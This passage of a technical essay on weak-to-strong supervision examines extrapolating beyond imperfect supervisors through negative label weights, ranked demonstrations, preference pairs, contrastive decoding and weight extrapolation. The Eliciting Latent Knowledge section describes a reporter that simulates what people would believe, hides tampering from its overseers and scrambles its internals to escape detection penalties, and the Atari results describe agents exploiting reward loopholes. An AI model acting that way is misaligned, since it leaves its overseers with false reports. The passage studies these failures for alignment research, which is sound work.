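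Li and Cai show that when the weights are estimated from correct labels, the extra error grows with the number of supervisors minus one, shrinks in proportion to the number of correct labels, and does not depend on how complex the student's representation is. With two supervisors there is only one number to estimate, so a sample of correct labels far too small to train the student could still be large enough to set γ. Like their other theorems, this one covers only students that are linear in their labels, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

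## Supervisor errors that no weighting can remove

Extrapolation adds a multiple of the difference between supervisors A and B to A's labels. If both always give the same answer to a question, the difference is zero, and the combined label is A's label whatever the multiple. Likewise, if any number of supervisors all answer $y$, the combination is $\sum_k w_k\,y = y$, because the weights add to one. Extrapolation can therefore change only labels on which the supervisors sometimes disagree.

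In the popular myths example, weights of 4 on A and −3 on B recovered the correct answers. The table applies these weights to that kind of question and to two others.

| Kind of question | A is right | B is right | Combined weight of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repeats the myth less often than B | 40% | 20% | 1.0 |
| Both always repeat the myth | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| A repeats the myth more often than B | 40% | 60% | −0.2 |

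In the last row, a student trained on B's labels alone would learn the correct answer, but extrapolation gives the myth a weight of 1.2. Extrapolation can even make the student learn the wrong answer to a question that both supervisors usually get right. If A is right 60% of the time and B 80%, the correct answer has a weight of 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, although the student would have learned it from either supervisor alone.

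Overall error rates can hide such failures. Suppose the myths make up one fifth of questions, and A and B are always wrong together on another 8%. Their error rates rise from 12% and 16% to 20% and 24%, and the formula now gives weights of 6 and −5. The combined error rate is zero only because an impossible error rate of −40% on the myths cancels the 100% error rate on the shared mistakes. The student still gets the 8% wrong. We could tell from the negative frequency on the myths that we had extrapolated too far, but we couldn't find the shared mistakes from the labels.

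### Errors must shrink in the same proportion

For the combination to be correct on every kind of question $x$, the errors must cancel on each kind separately:

$$w_A\,e_A(x) + w_B\,e_B(x) = 0 \quad\text{for all } x.$$

With fixed weights, this requires the ratio $e_A(x)/e_B(x)$ to be the same for every $x$. A single quality axis therefore describes two supervisors only if every error rate shrinks in the same proportion from B to A. For weights of 4 and −3, A must make each error three quarters as often as B does. The next table shows what happens when the ratio differs, for a kind of question that B gets wrong 80% of the time.

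| A's error rate | Combined error rate |
|---|---|
| 40% | −80% |
| 60% | 0% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 120% |

A student that only chooses between two answers still learns the correct one here if A's error rate is below 72.5%, but a student that predicts a number needs the exact proportion.

Adding supervisors relaxes the condition. With three supervisors, two weights are free, and these can usually cancel two kinds of error that shrink at different rates, such as myths and a preference for long answers. But adding supervisors doesn't help with an error that all of them make equally often.

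### Which errors the student inherits

So far the errors have been those in the labels, but the students in Li and Cai's simplest case inherit only the errors that they can represent. Let supervisor $k$ give the answer $g_k = f + e_k$, where $f$ is the correct answer and $e_k$ the error, both functions of the input. If such a student trains on the answers with weights $w_k$, its mean squared error is

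$$C + \Big\|\sum_k w_k\, e_k^{\text{in}}\Big\|^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the mean square over inputs and $e_k^{\text{in}}$ is the part of the error that the student can represent. The constant $C$ is the error of a student trained on correct labels, which is above zero if the representation cannot express the whole of $f$.

Two small examples in the paper show how this filtering changes the best weights. Suppose $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated error patterns, each with mean square 1, and the student can represent $u$ but not $v$. For instance, $u$ could be a preference for long answers, and $v$ a habit that depends on something missing from the student's features.

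In the first example, one supervisor's error is $u + v$ and a second's is $2v$. Their mean squared errors are 2 and 4, and the most accurate combination gives the second supervisor no weight. But the student inherits $u$ from the first supervisor and nothing from the second, so it should learn only from the second.

In the other example, the errors are $u + v$ and $u - v$. Averaging the two supervisors reduces the mean squared error from 2 to 1, but it doesn't help the student. The supervisors differ only in $v$, which the student would filter out anyway, and the student inherits $u$ under every weighting.

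The proportional-shrinkage condition therefore applies only to the errors that the student inherits. If those errors are $u$ for one supervisor and $2u$ for another, weights of 2 and −1 remove them, while the best mixture uses only the first supervisor.

Students that shrink their predictions towards zero, as many regularized models do, are harder to analyse. If the correct answer is always 1 and the student predicts half of whatever number it is taught, a supervisor that always answers 2 produces a perfect student, while a supervisor that always answers correctly produces a student that is off by 0.5.

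### Identical labels, opposite weights

We cannot determine the best weights from unlabelled data alone, because adding any function $h$ to the correct answer and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves the supervisors' answers unchanged.

Li and Cai's two worlds, in which the same answers call for opposite weights, show how this happens. Each input has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, which are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. In both worlds, the supervisors answer

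$$g_1 = 2u + z + v, \qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v.$$

The correct answer is $\tfrac12 u + v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12 u - v$ in the other. With a weight of $t$ on the first supervisor and $1 - t$ on the second, the student learns to predict $(4t-2)u + z$. In the first world, its mean squared error is

$$\left(4t - 2 - \tfrac12\right)^2 + 1 + 1.$$

The squared term is smallest at $t = 5/8$, where the student has the right coefficient on $u$. In the second world the right coefficient is $-\tfrac12$, so the best value is $t = 3/8$. Equal weights add 0.25 to the error in both worlds, and Li and Cai prove that no method without correct labels can guarantee a smaller loss.

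Of the other two terms, one comes from $v$, which the student cannot represent, so it would remain even with correct labels. The other comes from $z$, which both supervisors include in their answers although the correct answer does not depend on it. This shared error adds 1 to the student's error under any weights, so a student trained with the best weights has an error of 2, compared with 1 for a student trained on correct labels.

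Unlabelled data do not even show whether a student trained on a supervisor's labels will do better than the supervisor. In the first world, a student of supervisor 1 has an error of 4.25, worse than the supervisor's 3.25. In the second, the same student has an error of 8.25, better than the supervisor's 11.25.

Another example in the paper shows that knowing how accurate the supervisors are is not enough. The correct answer is $u + v + 2z$ in one world and $u + v - 2z$ in the other. One supervisor sees only $u$ and answers $u$, and the other sees only $v$ and answers $v$. Each has a mean squared error of 5 in both worlds. The student has a single feature, proportional to $u - v + 2z$, so weighting the supervisors unequally in its labels also makes its predictions depend on $z$.

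| Weights | Student's error, first world | Student's error, second world |
|---|---|---|
| 5/2 and −3/2 | 3.3 | 14 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 6 | 6 |
| −3/2 and 5/2 | 14 | 3.3 |

A student trained with the right negative weight does as well as one trained on correct labels, but with the wrong negative weight it does far worse than either supervisor. The extrapolated labels have a mean squared error of 12.5 even in the world where training on them works best. The right direction to extrapolate therefore depends on the student as well as the supervisors, and ranking the supervisors by accuracy may not reveal it.

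### What clean labels add

A small number of correct labels can resolve this ambiguity. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the predictions of two candidate students, the difference between their mean squared errors is

$$\mathbb{E}[s_1^2] - \mathbb{E}[s_2^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(s_1 - s_2)].$$

We can compute the first two terms from the predictions alone. Only the last term, a single number, requires correct answers. In the example with weights of 5/8 and 3/8, the students of the two supervisors differ by $4u$, so we only need to estimate the average of $f$ times $u$, which is ½ in one world and −½ in the other. Setting the weights from $n$ noise-free labels adds an expected $1/n$ to the student's error. With 20 labels this is 0.05, much less than the 0.25 for equal weights.

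The calculation would be the same if the student had 10,000 more features that neither supervisor's answers depended on. A student trained from scratch on correct labels would have to learn the coefficients of all those features, but to choose weights we only need to know how the correct answer varies along the directions in which the supervisors' students differ. With $m$ supervisors, at most $m - 1$ such directions exist, and fewer are unresolved if we know how the supervisors were trained.

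The extra error grows in proportion to the number of unresolved directions, and Li and Cai prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case. In their simulations with 2, 4 and 8 unresolved directions, the extra error multiplied by the number of labels was 2.16, 4.27 and 8.65 times the noise variance. The number of unresolved directions can be fractional because a direction may be partly resolved.

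Choosing the best weights still leaves the shared error in place. As the number of clean labels grows, it eventually becomes better to train on them directly and ignore the supervisors. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and Cai put this point at roughly

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2\,(d - d_{\text{unres}})}{R},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the clean labels, $d$ the effective number of features that the student must learn, $d_{\text{unres}}$ the number of unresolved directions, and $R$ the error that remains with the best weights, beyond what correct labels would leave. If $\sigma^2$ and $R$ are both 1 and the student must learn 1,000 features from two supervisors, the supervisors stop being useful at about 1,000 clean labels. If the shared error is a tenth as large, they remain useful up to about 10,000.

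Clean labels drawn at random can also miss the inputs that matter. If the supervisors' students differ mainly on a kind of input that occurs once in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 labels has a 37% chance of including no example of it.

### Students that are not linear in their labels

All these formulas rely on a property of linear students: training on a combination of supervisors' labels produces the same combination of the students trained on each supervisor's labels alone. Full fine-tuning of a neural network lacks this property, and even a linear student loses it if the experimenter chooses a new regularization strength for each set of weights. Without this property, the exact formula for the student's error no longer holds, and neither do the results on which numbers must be estimated from clean labels and how many labels this takes. Li and Cai cover fine-tuning only where a linear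 approximation holds and leave losses other than squared error, such as log loss, as an open problem.

The agreement limit still applies, because it concerns the labels before any student is trained on them. The reason for the ambiguity also still applies. If two worlds supply exactly the same data but have different correct answers, any training method produces the same student in both, and that student cannot be right in both.

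However, a pretrained network has knowledge that did not come from its supervisors. In the pirate-talk experiment, GPT-3.5 named Paul Newman although its supervisor had answered John Wayne. A student could likewise be right on a question that every supervisor gets wrong. No weighting of the labels would produce this correction, because every label on that question would train the student toward a wrong answer.

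### Do better supervisors make fewer of the same mistakes?

The practical value of extrapolation depends on how errors change as supervisors improve. An optimist would say that better supervisors of one kind mostly make fewer of the same mistakes, so the direction from worse to better is nearly always right. A sceptic would reply that all human judges share the mistakes that matter most, so those mistakes do not shrink at all.

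Results from image classifiers give the optimist some support. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) compared 66 models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For every pair, they measured how often the less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong. This happened on fewer than 9% of images for all pairs and fewer than 5% for 76% of pairs, and became rarer as the gap in accuracy grew. If two models with accuracies of 70% and 80% made independent errors, this would happen on 14% of images.

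The same figures imply that both models are wrong on 15% of images if the less accurate one alone is right on 5%. The better model has then corrected half of the weaker model's errors, and the other half make up three quarters of its own errors. Extrapolation could remove these shared errors if the better model corrects half of the weaker one's errors within every group of similar images, because the errors then shrink by the same proportion in each group. If it instead corrects all the errors in some groups and none in others, extrapolation cannot remove those in the uncorrected groups. Mania and Sra measured only the totals, which don't show how the errors are distributed.

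Language models reverse direction more often. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied "negative flips", questions that an older version of a model answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and Qwen3 chose the howler monkey. In each of five updates within a model family, the successor failed at least 8% of the programming problems that its predecessor had solved on one benchmark, and at least about 6% on another. Both figures are lower bounds calculated from the ranges in the paper.

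Extrapolating from the older version past the newer one would push every such answer further in the wrong direction. The researchers generated only one answer per question from each model, so some flips may come from near-ties that would balance out over similar questions. The rest would be hard to find, because no signal that Sheng and Lu tested was the best predictor of flips across all tasks and updates.

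Language models appear to share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two models with no publicly stated connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. More accurate models also chose the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, so the errors that remain as models improve may be the ones they share.

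*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models reached 84.3% accuracy, below the 90.5% of the best single model. The paper concludes that no unsupervised way of combining the models would recover the correct answers, but the vote is a mixture with equal positive weights, so it is little evidence about negative weights. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the models rarely all agreed on a wrong answer. This is weak support for the optimist, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time.

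Numerical estimates show a similar pattern. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked 15 small models for rough estimates of unknown quantities. The models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83 between pairs of models, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. If the errors had been independent, pooling the 15 models would have reduced the bias by a factor of 3.9, but in two of the paper's four comparisons pooling did not reduce it at all. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than other models. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error, since removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed it by only about 5%.

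Averaging removes little error when models' errors are highly correlated, but extrapolation can remove even perfectly correlated errors if the better model's errors are smaller by the same proportion on every question. None of these studies measured whether that condition holds. They also compared models, not human judges, so they do not show how much human error is shared by everyone.

### A student that models what people would believe

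The sceptic's main argument about human judges is theoretical. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. Its predictor forecasts what a camera will show, and its reporter uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter by watching videos from the camera and labelling them with their own answers.

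A thief might replace the diamond with a fake so that the video looks normal. The predictor may have to represent the theft to forecast the video correctly. A reporter that passes this information on is a direct translator. A reporter could instead be a human simulator, which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge the video correctly. When people are mistaken, only the human simulator matches their labels, so training favours it.

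The researchers then consider better-informed supervisors. Someone who planned the tampering would label it correctly even if an observer would miss it, and someone with AI assistants could learn to recognise other kinds of tampering. Each improvement adds examples that a simulator of the less informed person gets wrong. But a reporter can model the better-informed person instead, which lets it match all the labels and still fail on tampering that no labeller understands, such as an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that people don't know about.

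Suppose A watches the videos with AI assistants and B watches without them. If A notices some kind of tampering 40% of the time and B 20%, a weight of 4 on A's labels and −3 on B's recovers the truth about it. But if neither ever notices a second kind, both always answer that the diamond is safe when it happens, and combining their labels gives the same answer whatever the weights. The extrapolated labels are those of an imaginary person who notices more than A but still misses the second kind. A reporter that simulates this person fits the labels perfectly, while a direct translator is penalized for every theft the person misses. Leaving such cases out of the training data would remove the penalty, but the two reporters would then fit the data equally well.

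Something other than the labels has to break the tie in favour of the direct translator. The Alignment Research Center, which published the three researchers' report, offered prizes for ways to do this and received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* groups them by the counterexamples that defeat them. One idea was to penalise a reporter if another model could use its internal workings to predict human behaviour, but a human simulator could avoid the penalty by scrambling its workings. Another was to compress the predictor's information so that it could be used to answer questions but not to work out what people would believe. However, the compressor could simulate people itself and store their beliefs, including their errors.

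These counterexamples show that extrapolated labels cannot by themselves rule out a human simulator, but they do not show how often training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues set out to find methods that work in the worst case, and they consider it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer harder ones honestly. The Alignment Research Center is also unsure whether the counterexample about compression is computationally feasible. It expects that in practice the best compressor would translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

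The blind spot is absolute only if no supervisor ever notices the tampering. If A notices it 5% of the time and B never does, the correct answer becomes more likely than the wrong one once the extrapolation coefficient γ exceeds 9, where the weights are 10 on A and −9 on B. If the two supervisors' labels are sampled separately, these weights make the variance 181 times that of A alone. With the same γ, the student would also learn the wrong answer to any kind of question that B always gets right and A gets wrong more than 5% of the time. If better tools let A notice 40% of the tampering instead, a γ of just over 0.25 would be enough.

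## Extrapolating from rankings, preference pairs and model differences

Negative weights on labels or risks are not the only way to extrapolate. Other methods take a better and a worse example of something, such as two recordings, two answers or two versions of a model, and move further in the direction of the difference. The basic form is

$$\text{better} + \gamma\,(\text{better} - \text{worse}),$$

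where γ is the extrapolation coefficient. The methods apply it to different quantities, and some of them add the difference to a separate student instead of to the better example.

| Method | What it extrapolates | What supplies the order | What limits the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked demonstrations | A reward function | Game scores, human raters or added noise | Errors in the learned reward |
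| Preference pairs | The student's probabilities for whole answers | Usually the size of the models that wrote the answers | A penalty for leaving the starting model, and the length of training |
| Contrastive decoding | Probabilities of the next word | Preference training of a small model | The coefficient, and a rule that excludes unlikely words |
| Weight extrapolation | A network's parameters | Further training of the same model | The coefficient |

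### Ranked demonstrations

A demonstration is a recording of someone performing a task, such as playing a video game. An agent that copies demonstrations rarely outperforms the demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, a method meant to overcome this limit. T-REX learns what distinguishes better demonstrations from worse ones, then trains an agent to do more of it.

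T-REX first fits a reward function, a neural network $\hat r$ that gives a number to every state $s$ of the game. A demonstration's total is the sum over its states. For each pair in which demonstration $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j} \hat r(s)}{\exp \sum_{s\in\tau_i} \hat r(s) + \exp \sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}.$$

The loss is 0.31 if the totals are 2 for the better demonstration and 1 for the worse, and 1.31 if they are reversed. Reinforcement learning then trains an agent to maximize this reward. There is no coefficient γ to set, so the learned reward determines how far the agent goes beyond the demonstrations.

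The researchers tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game they recorded 12 demonstrations by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the score and the number of remaining lives from the reward network so that it could not read them off the screen. For all games but one, they trained the network on 6,000 pairs of short clips. The clip from the better demonstration never came from an earlier point in the game than the other clip, which encouraged rewards that grow as the player progresses. In a second experiment, crowd workers ranked the same demonstrations by watching pairs of videos.

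| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, crowd ranking | Pairs the crowd ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

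The agent beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games when trained on true rankings and in five when trained on crowd rankings. These scores come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. When novice human players provided the demonstrations, again ranked by true score, T-REX beat the best demonstration in three of five games. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600.

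In the failures, the learned reward stopped tracking the true one. In Pong, the reward network learned to assign higher rewards to long games that neither side clearly won. In Q*bert, the learned reward predicted the scores of better games poorly, yet the agent scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration because it found a repeatable way to lure an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration contained. In one experiment on a simulated four-legged robot, the best demonstration covered a distance of 54.6 and the T-REX agent only 7.3, while an agent trained on the true reward reached 182.

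In most of these experiments, the researchers ranked the demonstrations by their true score, which people who train a student on imperfect supervisors do not have. But T-REX worked about as well on most of the robot tasks when the researchers ranked the demonstrations by the order in which the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better.

### Making a worse demonstrator with noise

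*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains an agent to imitate the demonstrator, then makes the agent worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones. In the Atari experiments, the share of random actions was 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, with 20 games at each level. D-REX ranks games with fewer random actions higher and passes the ranked games to T-REX.

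D-REX assumes that the demonstrator plays better than chance and that more noise makes the clone play worse. Both assumptions held approximately in the researchers' tests. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, including six of seven Atari games, though its results were the best of three runs. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5 and the best demonstration scored 14. In Q*bert, it exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points.

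The paper also proves a sufficient condition for doing better than the demonstrator on average. Let $J^*$ be the expected return of the best possible agent and $J_D$ the demonstrator's. Extrapolation succeeds if

$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\delta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the trained agent's behaviour is from the best agent's, and $\delta$ is the factor by which each later step counts less. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta$ is 0.99, so that the return cannot exceed 100. If the learned reward is off by up to 0.1 in some states, the second term is 20, and the guarantee covers only demonstrators who fall at least 20 points short of the best agent. It therefore says little about improving on a demonstrator who is already good.

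A small $\epsilon$ is hard to achieve if the demonstrator has bad habits. Suppose a player always wastes time in one corner of the screen. The clone does too, but less often as the noise increases, so the corner looks like a place good players visit and the learned reward may favour it. Correcting one supervisor's labels with their opposites has the same weakness, because neither method includes someone who makes the systematic error more often.

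### Preferring a weak model's answers to a weaker one's

Language-model developers have many pairs of answers of unequal quality. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on such pairs by raising the probability of the chosen answer, $y_c$, relative to the rejected one, $y_r$. Its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c)}{\pi_0(y_c)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r)}{\pi_0(y_r)}\right),$$

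where $\pi$ gives the student's probabilities, $\pi_0$ gives its probabilities before training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the method holds the student near its starting point, and is unrelated to the penalty strength in V-REx.

If supervisor A writes all the chosen answers and supervisor B all the rejected ones, this is the loss of a classifier that must tell which of two answers came from A. The best classifier compares the probabilities that A and B give to each answer. With unlimited data and a flexible enough student, the minimum is therefore

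$$\log \pi = \log \pi_0 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,(\log \pi_A - \log \pi_B) + \text{constant}.$$

This is extrapolation with γ = 1/β, but it starts from the student instead of from A, so a student already better than both supervisors could still improve.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) first tested this idea on a quality they could count, the number of bold section headings in a response. They wrote responses with different numbers of headings and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that used 5.9 headings on average.

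| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate responses with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Pair 3 headings with 3 | 6.1 |

The reversed and equal pairs show that the direction of the difference caused the increase. The model went far beyond both sources, but 81 headings is too many, since it had learned to turn almost every word into a heading. The formula set no limit on the increase, because A never writes responses with two headings and B never writes responses with three, which makes the ratio of their probabilities unlimited. Neither source ever writes six or more headings, so the data could not show whether 81 was better than six. The model also overshot without pairs, reaching 24.6 headings after imitating responses with nine.

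The gains in general quality were much smaller. Geng and colleagues took a public set of preference pairs and removed the answers of every model with a chat rating near or above that of the 3-billion-parameter Llama. An 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 63.9 on eight benchmarks before training. Training it to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average to 56.1, while training it to prefer them to the rejected ones raised it to 64.5. Training it to prefer its own answers to those of the smaller Llama raised its average to 64.3, and training it on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2.

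In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues started from an intermediate version of Tülu 3, an openly documented 8-billion-parameter model. Tülu 3's developers had used much stronger models to write and judge preference data. Geng and colleagues replaced these data with pairs in which a small model wrote the chosen answer and an even smaller one wrote the rejected answer. Nobody judged the individual answers. The results are averages over 11 benchmarks.

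| Preference data | Better source | Worse source | Student afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | – | 63.0 |

The student's average score started at 57.2, so in all three cases it ended above both its starting point and its better source. With the first set of pairs, the student exceeded both on only seven of the 11 benchmarks. On grade-school mathematics it rose from 76.0 to 83.4, against the better source's 77.7. On a harder mathematics test it improved from 31.2 to 42.6 but remained far below the source's 63.1. Some of the student's lead came from skills it already had. On a reading test it scored 62.0 against the source's 31.5, but it had started at 61.2.

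The researchers formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen models of different sizes. Results improved as the quality gap between the paired models grew to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. Training made the student worse when the chosen answers came from the largest model and the rejected answers came from either of the next two largest. In these pairs, both models were much stronger than the student, and the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell during training. The researchers suspect that the student was learning to avoid good answers.

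### When the difference between two weak teachers helps

Geng and colleagues also prove that such training can work in a simple model. The inputs $x$ are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with the same variance in every direction. The correct answer is yes when $\theta^*\!\cdot x \ge 0$, where $\theta^*$ is an unknown vector. The student and the two teachers each use this rule with their own vector in place of $\theta^*$. The smaller the angle between that vector and $\theta^*$, the higher the accuracy. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of these angles for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher.

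Training uses a simplified preference loss, the log probability of the worse teacher's answer minus that of the better teacher's. If all vectors have length 1, the average update moves the student along a straight line:

$$\theta(\lambda) = \theta_0 + \lambda\,(\theta_c - \theta_r).$$

The student improves at first if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, e_0\cdot(e_c - e_r) > 0,$$

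where $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ are the parts of the three vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which are their errors. The first term is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other. The second does harm if the difference between the teachers' errors points the same way as the student's own error. In many dimensions, errors in random directions are nearly perpendicular, so this term is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, at least 90% of random teacher pairs help once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

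The theorem also requires enough data and training that stops at the right time. In this example, if the errors are exactly perpendicular, we can calculate the accuracy at every distance.

| Distance λ | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% |
| 0.08 | 80.2% |
| 0.16 | 80.0% |
| 1 | 71% |
| Unlimited | 57% |

The largest possible gain in this example is 0.2 percentage points, and it disappears at about twice the best distance. A student that goes much further ends up worse than both teachers. The theorem explains why improvement is possible, but the example gives no reason to expect a gain as large as the six points in the Tülu experiment. In that experiment, preference training may also have brought out abilities the model already had.

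The result also doesn't show that we can generally extrapolate past the better teacher. If we start from that teacher instead of a separate student, and the two teachers' errors are perpendicular, the left side of the condition becomes $-\alpha_r(1-\alpha_c^2)$. This is negative whenever the worse teacher is better than chance, so the first step away from the worse teacher lowers accuracy. Averaging the two teachers would do better, because their errors would partly cancel. Extrapolation from the better teacher works if the worse one has the same error to a greater degree, which is the single-axis condition again.

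### Contrasting a model with its earlier self

A model before and after preference training is more likely to meet that condition than two unrelated models. *Contrastive decoding*, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses the difference between two models while generating text. At each step, a language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) contrasts a small model after preference training, A, with the same model before it, B. The score of a token is

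$$\log \pi_A - (1-\alpha)\log \pi_B,$$

where $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Apart from an overall scale, this equals $\log\pi_A + \gamma(\log\pi_A - \log\pi_B)$ with γ = (1 − α)/α. Ordinary decoding has an α of 1 and a γ of 0. An α of 0.5 gives a γ of 1, and an α of 0.3 gives about 2.3.

The ratio between the two probabilities can be large even for a very unlikely token. If A gives a token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and B gives it 1 in 10 million, the ratio is 1,000, although the token is probably a poor choice. The method therefore excludes tokens whose probability under A is below a set fraction of the most likely token's.

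The contrast produces training data for a larger student, which first imitates the contrastive answers. The student then writes its own answers, and DPO trains it to prefer the contrastive answers over its own. Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters supervised models of 7 and 8 billion parameters from the same families. The table gives average scores on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares each answer with a reference model's.

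| Model | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Small model after preference training (A) | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| Large model at the start | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| After imitating A's ordinary answers | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| After the best rival method, WeakTeacher | 43.5 | 32.6 |
| After imitating the contrastive answers | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| After both stages | 52.7 | 41.6 |

The Llama figure for A is the mean of its four component scores. The paper prints this mean as 29.6. Three other baselines made the large models worse. Two of these were the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues had used and imitation of the answers the small model gave before its preference training.

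The students scored higher than both the better source and their own starting point. A fairer comparison keeps the size fixed by training the small model, as it was before preference training, on the contrastive answers. After both stages, it scored 45.5 for Qwen and 34.6 for Llama, again higher than A. The most direct evidence that the contrast helps is that imitating contrastive answers improved the large models by 12.1 and 9.5 points more than imitating ordinary ones. However, excluding unlikely tokens may have contributed to this gain by removing some random errors.

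The best results came with α between 0.3 and 0.5, or γ between about 1 and 2.3. This improvement in chat quality did not carry over to factual or mathematical accuracy. On seven tests with fixed answers, including general knowledge and grade-school mathematics, the fully trained students stayed within one point of their starting scores. The contrast instead strengthened the kind of answer that preference training had favoured.

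### Extrapolating model weights

It is also possible to extrapolate the parameters of a network, usually called its weights, without generating any data. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, start with a model that has learned to follow instructions, with parameters $\theta_0$, and a version of it after preference training, with parameters $\theta_1$. They compute a third model,

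$$\theta_2 = \theta_1 + \gamma\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

If preference training improved the model but stopped too early, a small step further should improve it again. Training may stop early because it includes a penalty for moving far from $\theta_0$. The argument relies on a first-order approximation, so it supports only small steps.

Zheng and colleagues tried the method on twelve public models, with γ between 0.1 and 0.5, and it improved all of them. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were 0.3 to 4.5 points after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. One 20-billion-parameter model gained 10.1 points before the correction and 2.4 after it, so much of its apparent improvement probably came from longer answers.

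In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained the same model on different shares of a preference data set. These are its length-corrected scores.

| Share of the data | Before extrapolation | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

With extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data outperformed the one trained on all of it. As γ increased, the score from an outside reward model rose to a peak and then fell. For the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small γ made the answers much longer without a lasting improvement. The preferred answers in the data averaged 319 tokens, compared with 277 for the rejected ones. The researchers suspect that the model had learned a bias towards length for its own sake and that extrapolation exaggerated it.

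The choice of models also matters. Extrapolation failed when the two models had been trained separately, and when the worse one was only pretrained and the better one had been trained to follow instructions. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports the same failure for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. As γ increased from 0.1 to 0.9, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 38.3% on a set of reasoning tasks and from 38.4% to 13.8% on a test of professional knowledge.

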